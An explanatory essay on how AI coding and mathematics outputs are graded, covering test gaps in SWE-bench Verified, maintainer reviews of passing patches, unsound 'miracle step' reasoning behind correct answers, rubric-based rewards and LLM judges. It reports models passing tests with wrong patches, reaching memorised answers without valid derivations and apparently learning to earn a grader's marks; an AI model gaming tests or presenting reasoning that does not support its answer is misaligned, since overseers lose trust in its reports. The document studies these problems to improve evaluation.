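An AI grader isn't necessarily good enough just because it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with one another. Messer and colleagues reject this argument, which turns a weakness of human grading into a low bar for machines. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors and an AI grader scored 26 questions for each of five students. The instructors' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.77, while the AI's kappa was 0.87 with one instructor and 0.84 with the other. The AI may have agreed more closely with each instructor because its scores tended to fall between theirs, or because it followed the rubric more literally than either. With only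 five students, the differences could also be due to chance.

Many evaluations don't report enough for readers to judge how far their graders agreed. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He picked the papers to cover particular topics and problems, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

Developers can improve the standard by having at least two people score each solution independently and settle large differences by discussion, then publishing how closely the scores agreed before the discussion. They can also include some solutions whose soundness they have established separately, such as program B and the running-average program, and check how the graders score those before using their scores to judge an AI.

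## Grading code by running tests

Running tests removes disagreement between graders, but someone has to choose the tests, and that choice can favour some solutions over others.

### How a test-based grader works

In a course, the instructor writes a set of tests, called a test suite. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. For the rainfall exercise, two of them might be:

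```python
assert rainfall_average([2, 4, 6, 99999]) == 4
assert rainfall_average([1, -5, 3, 99999]) == 2
```

A program that crashes on a test's input fails that test. The student gets full marks if the program passes every test, and some courses give a share of the marks for each test passed.

Awarding marks for each test passed gives no partial credit for the method. Program B passes three of the four rainfall inputs in the first table and program A passes none, so B would get 75% and A would get nothing.

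Tests that require an exact match can also reject correct programs. Suppose the exercise allows decimals and the instructor copies the expected output from a solution that keeps a total. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, that solution gives 0.20000000000000004, because computers store most decimals only approximately. The running-average program gives 0.2, so it would fail. Instructors can avoid this by accepting any answer within a small margin of the expected output.

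Benchmarks for AI coding agents apply the same method to real software. The best known, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or request), which a developer resolved with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers then merged into its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which goes like this:

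1. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.
3. The grader applies the patch, along with the tests from the developer's pull request.
4. The grader runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.
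5. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

SWE-bench uses the developer's patch as the reference. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

### Checking an instructor's tests

In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2018), Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler examined test suites from an accelerated introductory course at a selective US university. Students submitted tests along with their programs, so the researchers could use those tests to look for faults that the instructors' tests had missed.

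First they had to exclude what they call *over-zealous* tests, which require more than the assignment does. Suppose an assignment asks students to store numbers in a binary search tree, with smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right, but doesn't mention duplicates. A student who puts duplicates on the left may write a test that requires this, and it will reject correct programs that put them on the right. Checking the test against the instructor's program won't expose the problem if that program also puts duplicates on the left.

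Wrenn and colleagues therefore wrote two to seven correct programs for each assignment, deliberately varying them where the assignment left a choice open. They trusted a student's tests only if those tests accepted all of these programs. The table shows the share of student programs that each set of tests marked as faulty.

| Assignment | Instructor's tests only | With student tests that accept the instructor's program | With student tests that accept several correct programs |
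|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Recommendation system | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| File system commands | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce | 28% | 89% | 57% |

The last column should be closest to the truth. On the MapReduce assignment, which used a method for processing large data sets, the instructor's tests accepted 72% of the programs, but the screened student tests found faults in about two-fifths of those. The instructors had refined their test suites over several years and assumed they were thorough. The middle column shows the opposite error. On the document assignment, overly strict tests rejected nearly all the programs counted as correct in the last column.

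None of the student test suites for the recommendation assignment passed the screening, so there was nothing to check the instructor's suite against, even though it seemed to have no gaps.

Wrenn and colleagues counted a program as faulty if it failed any test, so their figures don't separate slips like A's from shortcuts like B's.

### Patches that pass but behave differently

SWE-bench's tests also have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but check the result too loosely. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines how much such gaps matter, using 877 passing patches that three AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

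The benchmark ran only the test files that the developer had changed in the original pull request. Running all of each project's test files showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference patch passed. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoder couldn't handle.

To cover the remaining gaps, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It then runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch to filter out results that vary by chance. PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch.

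One of these patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with whole-number coordinates, saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the unwanted error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

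But a difference in behaviour doesn't always mean a patch is wrong. The rainfall exercise doesn't say what to print when there are no valid readings, so one program might print 0 and another "no data". A test could detect the difference, but neither program breaks a rule. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand.

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
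| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Another six resolved it only for some inputs. Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only on inputs for which the program's behaviour was undefined.

Most of the patches couldn't be judged because the issue didn't specify the behavior on which they differed. One issue was about an error when saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch prevented the error by dropping the figure's link to its canvas, the object that displays it, and left the link empty when a user reloaded the figure. This is a common way to handle such errors. The reference patch made the canvas available again after reloading, but the issue didn't include that requirement.

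Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecidable patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. One researcher made most of the judgements and discussed only the doubtful cases with a second, so the study didn't measure how much two people would have agreed. PatchDiff relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, and a stronger one might have found more differences.

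Estimates of how often incorrect code passes depend on the tests used. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches for the original SWE-bench that found 12.75% were wrong but passed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 passing repairs to competition programs that differed from the reference and found only four wrong. Competition organisers design their tests to catch incorrect solutions. The models also started from nearly correct programs, which left less room for new mistakes.

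### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study in which four active maintainers, the people who normally judge patches, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

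The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. Patches that failed the automated tests counted as rejected. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

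Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. Even after the adjustment, they would have rejected about 42% of the passing AI patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for that uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would remain across that range, but its size would vary from about 16 to 30 points.

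Only some of the rejections concern soundness. When maintainers requested changes, they chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

A patch with either of the first two faults is a false positive for the tests, but one with poor style may use a valid method. The 24-point gap therefore can't be used to estimate how often the tests accept code that doesn't work. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller review, likewise treated a patch as ready to merge only if it also had adequate tests, documentation and formatting.

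Faulty function still accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of rejections, according to METR's report as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more faults in core function among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, more patches passed the tests but fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

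Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When patches were counted as successful if they reached 80%, rather than if maintainers accepted them, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. Many rejected patches therefore seem to have needed more than minor changes, although maintainers could also lower this rating for poor style.

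METR cautions that the agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. It thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. It also notes that the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and that they may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

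The study also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one setup for running the agents, and newer models might do better. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the effect of the project is hard to separate from the effect of the reviewer. Acceptance rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but METR considers that evidence weak.

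### Tests that reject correct patches

The main comparison in METR's study assumes that the tests never reject a patch that a maintainer would merge. METR checked 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. Those patches weren't a random sample, and an audit that OpenAI had published on 23 February 2026 suggests that tests reject valid work more often than that.

OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

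- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer had chosen, so a patch that worked but used another name failed immediately.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for extra behaviour. One pull request had fixed three problems with a SymPy function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
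- **Other faults (5.1%)** didn't fit either group.

The audit covered tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and 362 of the 500 weren't audited. Even so, 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

An unfair test can also favour a model that was trained on the answer. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or specific details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

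It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, a date given by Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks by reading the projects' files and running tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, with four main kinds of fault:

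| Fault | What is wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Rejects sound work |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and a developer couldn't reasonably infer | Rejects sound work |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete work |
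| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Rejects work that follows the prompt |

The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Most of the faults therefore counted against sound work. But the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed tests with low coverage, which lead to passes rather than failures.

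The 80.3% score is hard to reconcile with so many unfair tasks. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks not broken, so at least 14.4 points of the score must have come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little could explain about 9.4 of those points. On the remaining tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution, or the engineers may have wrongly called the task broken. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with the broken tasks excluded.

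Adding tests to catch bad patches can also cause correct patches to fail. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a strengthened version of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Its creators had first revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch.

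In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with tests written by AI systems. The best setup produced tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch for 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also met the standards for accepting other correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones on only 9.21% of tasks.

### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

Ganhotra documents that AI companies kept reporting scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in the spring of 2026, sometimes with a footnote about memorisation. Benchmarks now in use include Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, ProgramBench and FrontierCode 2.0. Three of these handle unstated requirements in quite different ways.

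Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks are meant to state nearly all of their requirements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt specifies which version of NetworkX the hidden tests will compare against and how much faster the new code has to be. If a model fails such a test, a missing requirement is unlikely to be the reason, but the task doesn't show whether the model could have worked out the requirements for itself.

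In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an AI agent wrote the tests, and each had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. In an ordinary programming assignment, that screening would let through tests that reject correct solutions, because it uses only one correct program. But in ProgramBench the original program's behaviour is the specification, and if the agent being tested is unsure how to handle an unusual input, it can try it on the original.

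FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition released on 27 October 2026, deliberately leaves some requirements for the model to infer. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, a solution may also have to fix the same bug elsewhere. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for whether they would merge a solution. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

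These criteria can cover design as well as function, so a low score may reflect code that works but doesn't suit the project. Writing them in advance makes one maintainer's standards easier to apply consistently, but another maintainer might set different ones.

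## Grading the reasoning behind a correct answer

In mathematics, the usual quick check compares the final answer with a key and ignores the working.

### Answers, steps and whole arguments

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise in which each round reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. Two small language models correctly answered that it also started at (−7, −1).

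One model worked backwards but counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because two rounds return any point to where it started. With four rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong. The other model showed that two rounds change nothing and concluded that six change nothing either. When it then checked its answer, it wrote (7, 1) for a point that should have been (7, 3).

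Grading by final answer accepts any solution that matches the answer key, whether or not its reasoning is sound. It takes little work, but it depends on the key being right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective.

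In grading by step, a grader checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count a solution as sound only if every step is, and under that rule both reflection solutions fail. This is harsh on the second model, which made its error after establishing the answer. The rule also makes long solutions more likely to be failed by mistake. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a flawless 30-step solution has only a 55% chance of passing (0.98³⁰).

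Graders often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Checking steps separately can also miss omissions. A proof that covers even numbers but leaves out odd ones may contain no false step until the conclusion that every case is covered.

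Good steps also don't guarantee a good argument. *ProofGap* (2026) tested models on single gaps taken from written solutions and on the full exercises those gaps came from. With eight attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 87.9% of the gaps but solved only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises, respectively.

Someone who grades the whole argument judges whether the steps together establish the conclusion, and how much each flaw matters. This grader would reject the first reflection solution and accept the second. Deciding how many flaws to forgive is hard. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, experts who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs used the mathematics journals' standard of "accept with minor revisions", and some proofs were borderline. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) sets an explicit threshold, giving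 a complete proof 7, a proof with one or two minor local defects 6 or 5, and everything else 0.

### Six types of unsound solution

Mang and colleagues wanted to know how a model can reason badly and still get the right answer. They collected 680 solutions to 170 problems, mostly from competitions, written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with a reward for correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of faults, and four human annotators checked the solutions and revised the list. It ended up with six types, shown here with simplified examples:

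| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Asked for the largest solution of *x*² = 2*x*, divides by *x* and gets 2, without considering *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds that *n*² + *n* is even for 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After several confused steps, writes the correct *x* = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
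| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true in this problem | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Cancelling the 6s is like program B, since the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. The claim about *n*² + *n* needs only one more line, because the expression equals *n*(*n* + 1) and one of any two consecutive integers is even. An error that doesn't affect the answer can be as minor as the second reflection model's slip. A single rate of "unsound" solutions therefore combines methods that would fail on other problems with methods that need a small repair.

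One solution can also have several faults. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. After two failed guesses, it gave the correct pair without explanation, which is a miracle step. It then declared the pair a solution after testing only *n* = 1. Its argument that there were no other pairs contained an algebra error, but the error did not affect the final answer.

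### Answers that models may have memorised

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working. They used beam search, which keeps track of the most probable continuations of a text, to list its 64 likeliest answers to each problem. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, which is too often to be explained by chance. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the benchmarks, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

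The right answer was on the list for 83% of the problems where the model used miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of fault. Mang and colleagues suggest that many of these problems and their answers were in the model's training data, so it could skip to a memorized answer when a derivation failed.

They describe this evidence as correlational. Finding the correct answer among 64 candidates is weak evidence that the model memorised it, and a problem whose answer is easy to guess would produce both a high recall rate and more miracle steps. For a problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which could just as well come from a rough estimate. Repeating the experiment with problems written after the model's training would be a better test, because the model couldn't have memorised their answers.

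### How often correct answers have unsound reasoning

In a 2025 study, Guo and colleagues collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and three of them in turn reviewed each judgement. Of the 117 correct answers, 58 (49.6%) had sound reasoning.

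| Source of problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 of 59 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 52 of 56 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 13 of 31 | 0 |

The zero for the IMO is partly due to its questions, whose answers are often easy to guess from small cases, with most of the difficulty in proving them. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked for all functions that satisfy an equation. The model found that *f*(*x*) = *kx* works and gave that as its answer, without showing that no other function does.

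Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators grade five models on 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO. Each evaluator had an olympiad medal or had completed or was pursuing a relevant PhD. On the problems with a definite final answer, the models answered between 31% and 63% correctly. For three models, none of those correct answers came with a fully correct solution. For o1 and o3-mini, 12.5% and 14.3% did, but these figures equal one in eight and one in seven, so they may rest on very few solutions.

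Mang and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions selected to be hard. Their small Qwen model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but its reasoning for those correct answers was always unsound. Human annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because the model tended to leave out steps and the annotators couldn't always tell whether it had justified them.

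For newer models the closest measurement is in physics. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. They then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the argument:

- Eight were in an abandoned line of thought, or the model repaired them before reaching its conclusion.
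- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation that didn't change the requested answer.
- Two were in the argument that the answer depended on.

One of the last two solutions concerned whether a mute on a violin bridge makes a certain resonance frequency go up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

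The rates of unsound reasoning behind correct answers, half in one study and a sixth in another a year later, are not directly comparable because the studies covered different subjects and applied different standards. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors and let a plausible claim pass without proof, whereas Guo and colleagues also counted unjustified conclusions. Under the more lenient rule, concluding from three examples that *n*² + *n* is always even might pass, since the claim is true. The 24 labels are also less certain than the answers, because the lead author had to settle 16 of them. Still, only two of the 154 correct answers rested on a bad argument, so current models seem likely to do this less often than the 2025 figures suggest.

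*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, reports a similar-looking figure for how often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how often a correct answer has sound reasoning behind it. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still had a correct final answer. In the physics study, 24 of the 107 solutions with an error (22%) did.

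### Training on a score for the reasoning

An outcome reward gives both reflection solutions a 1. Mang and colleagues replaced it with a *Rubric Reward Model*, a small language model that scores the whole solution. Given the problem, a 10-point rubric for that problem, and the solution, it writes an analysis and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1. A solution that jumps to the right answer might get 0.3.

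Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, under instructions to allow any valid method and to require what unsound solutions leave out, such as an explicit link between one step and the next. Gemini also scored a set of sample solutions, and a Qwen3 model learned to reproduce Gemini's scores. In the final stage of that training, the reward was 1 − |*s* − *g*|/10, where *s* is the model's score and *g* is Gemini's, so a score 3 points off received a reward of 0.7.

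The resulting model identified unsound solutions better than both an existing model that scores individual steps and a Qwen3 model given only a list of the six faults. Of the solutions it gave zero, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks.

Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems, one with the outcome reward and the other with the rubric reward.

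| Result | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, also requiring sound reasoning (Verified Pass@1024) | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Solutions with neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Solutions with errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed derivations. In the second reflection solution, for example, the model trained with the rubric reward made its error in an extra check.

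Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the rubric-trained model could have learned to suit Gemini's preferences. To check for this, people graded about 860 of the two models' correct answers. Their grades matched Gemini's 88.1% of the time and showed no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. When Gemini was wrong, it had usually rejected a sound solution.

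However, the improvement appears smaller in the human labels. People judged the reasoning unsound in about 38% of the correct answers from the outcome-trained model and 33% of those from the rubric-trained one. The table's fault counts also leave out any solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. This probably makes the rubric-trained model look better than it is, because it had learned to earn those marks.

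It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubrics, because the rubric-trained model learned indirectly from Gemini, a much stronger model, while the other model had only an answer key. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that having Gemini score solutions without rubrics would have cost too much.

### Computer-checked proof

A proof checker is stricter than any rubric. In Lean, the most widely used one in recent AI work, a person or an AI system writes both a theorem and its proof as code. Lean checks that every step follows from its rules and from results already proved, and the proof fails if any step doesn't. If a proof passes without gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem is true exactly as the code states it.

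Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most grading. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal proof took about 40 hours. In September 2026, OpenAI took 17 hours to verify a 166-page research paper in Lean.

Proof checkers give no partial credit. A misspelt name makes a proof fail just as a false step does, much as a single character makes program A fail its tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a checker for a simpler proof language that tolerates minor slips and reports the first substantive error. Proofs graded with this checker showed that models often planned a proof well but made errors in carrying it out.

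A proof checker also can't determine whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Suppose a specification for the rainfall program requires its output to lie between the smallest and largest valid readings. A checker could certify program B, because a midpoint always lies in that range. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses the term *misformalization* for a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one. Sometimes the original wording is also unclear. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced an AI-generated proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but the published wording was vague and nobody was sure that he had settled the intended version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a further formal proof two days later fully resolved the problem.

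A correct formal proof of a theorem doesn't show that a written proof of it is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. A grader who accepted the written proof because the Lean proof passed would have given a false positive.

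OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-produced proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof was released as both a paper and a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. To bound one quantity, the paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean proof needs five, so the bound checked in Lean is weaker than the paper's. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in each version. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still have to check them.

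In another case the written proof did have a gap. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how the proving system Aristotle completed a formal proof from a draft by ChatGPT. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a construction in the draft didn't work. They translated the formal proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the construction with one that worked.

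### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

A model's written solution may not describe how it got the answer. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its internal activity. A model that has memorized an answer could also write a tidy derivation for it afterwards.

This objection matters little to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right. If the written argument is valid, its conclusion is true regardless of how the model arrived at it, and a reader can check the argument or adapt it to another problem.

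If the argument is invalid, the reader's only support for the answer is the model's track record. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows how little an unsupported right answer can be worth. The models in this experiment answered questions that depended on a hidden fact, which they could look up. Each question had two versions that differed only in that fact, so a guess that was right for one was wrong for the other. In one test of 64 cases, the model gave a definite answer without the evidence it needed in 21, and 11 of those answers were right. A grader who looked for evidence would have caught all 21, while one using only an answer key would have caught just the 10 wrong ones. When the researchers made the model look up the missing facts, all 64 answers were correct and supported.

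The objection is stronger when someone uses a good derivation to predict how the model will do on other problems. A fall in miracle steps could mean that the rubric-trained model now works out its answers, or that it still remembers some of them and has learned to write better derivations. The rise in correct final answers, from 57.9% to 83.9%, suggests that it learned more than how to present its work. But AIME 2024 was public before the model's training, so new problems would also be a better test of whether it did.

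## How accurately language models grade

Judging a whole argument requires reading it, and when there are thousands to grade, a language model usually does the reading. Researchers have tested how well these models grade by giving them proofs and programs that experts had already marked.

### What a judge receives and returns

ProofAutoGrader, which Google DeepMind built from Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade olympiad proofs, is a typical LLM judge. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints its prompt. The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for awarding points on that problem, and the solution to grade. It also includes instructions to check every step and to be careful with solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The model writes out its analysis and ends with a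 score in a fixed format, which a program extracts.

ProofAutoGrader can give only four scores: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less. A proof that an expert would give 3 or 4 must therefore get 1 or 6. Luong and colleagues calculate that, on their own benchmark, even a perfect grader limited to these scores would be off by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about a quarter of a point.

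Other judges see only the problem and the solution, and have to work out for themselves what a complete solution would require.

Researchers use several measures to compare a judge's scores with experts' scores. Suppose experts give three proofs of the same problem 0, 2 and 7 points, and two judges grade the same proofs:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the three proofs | 2, 3, 7 | 2, 0, 7 |
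| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1.33 |
| Bias | +1 | 0 |
| Within one point of the experts | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 1 | 0.33 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Bias is the average error, counting overscoring as positive and underscoring as negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Without ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of proofs the judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Judge 1 is too generous but would be fine for choosing the best proof. Judge 2 has no bias, but it ranks a worthless proof above one that makes some progress.

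### How much a marking scheme helps

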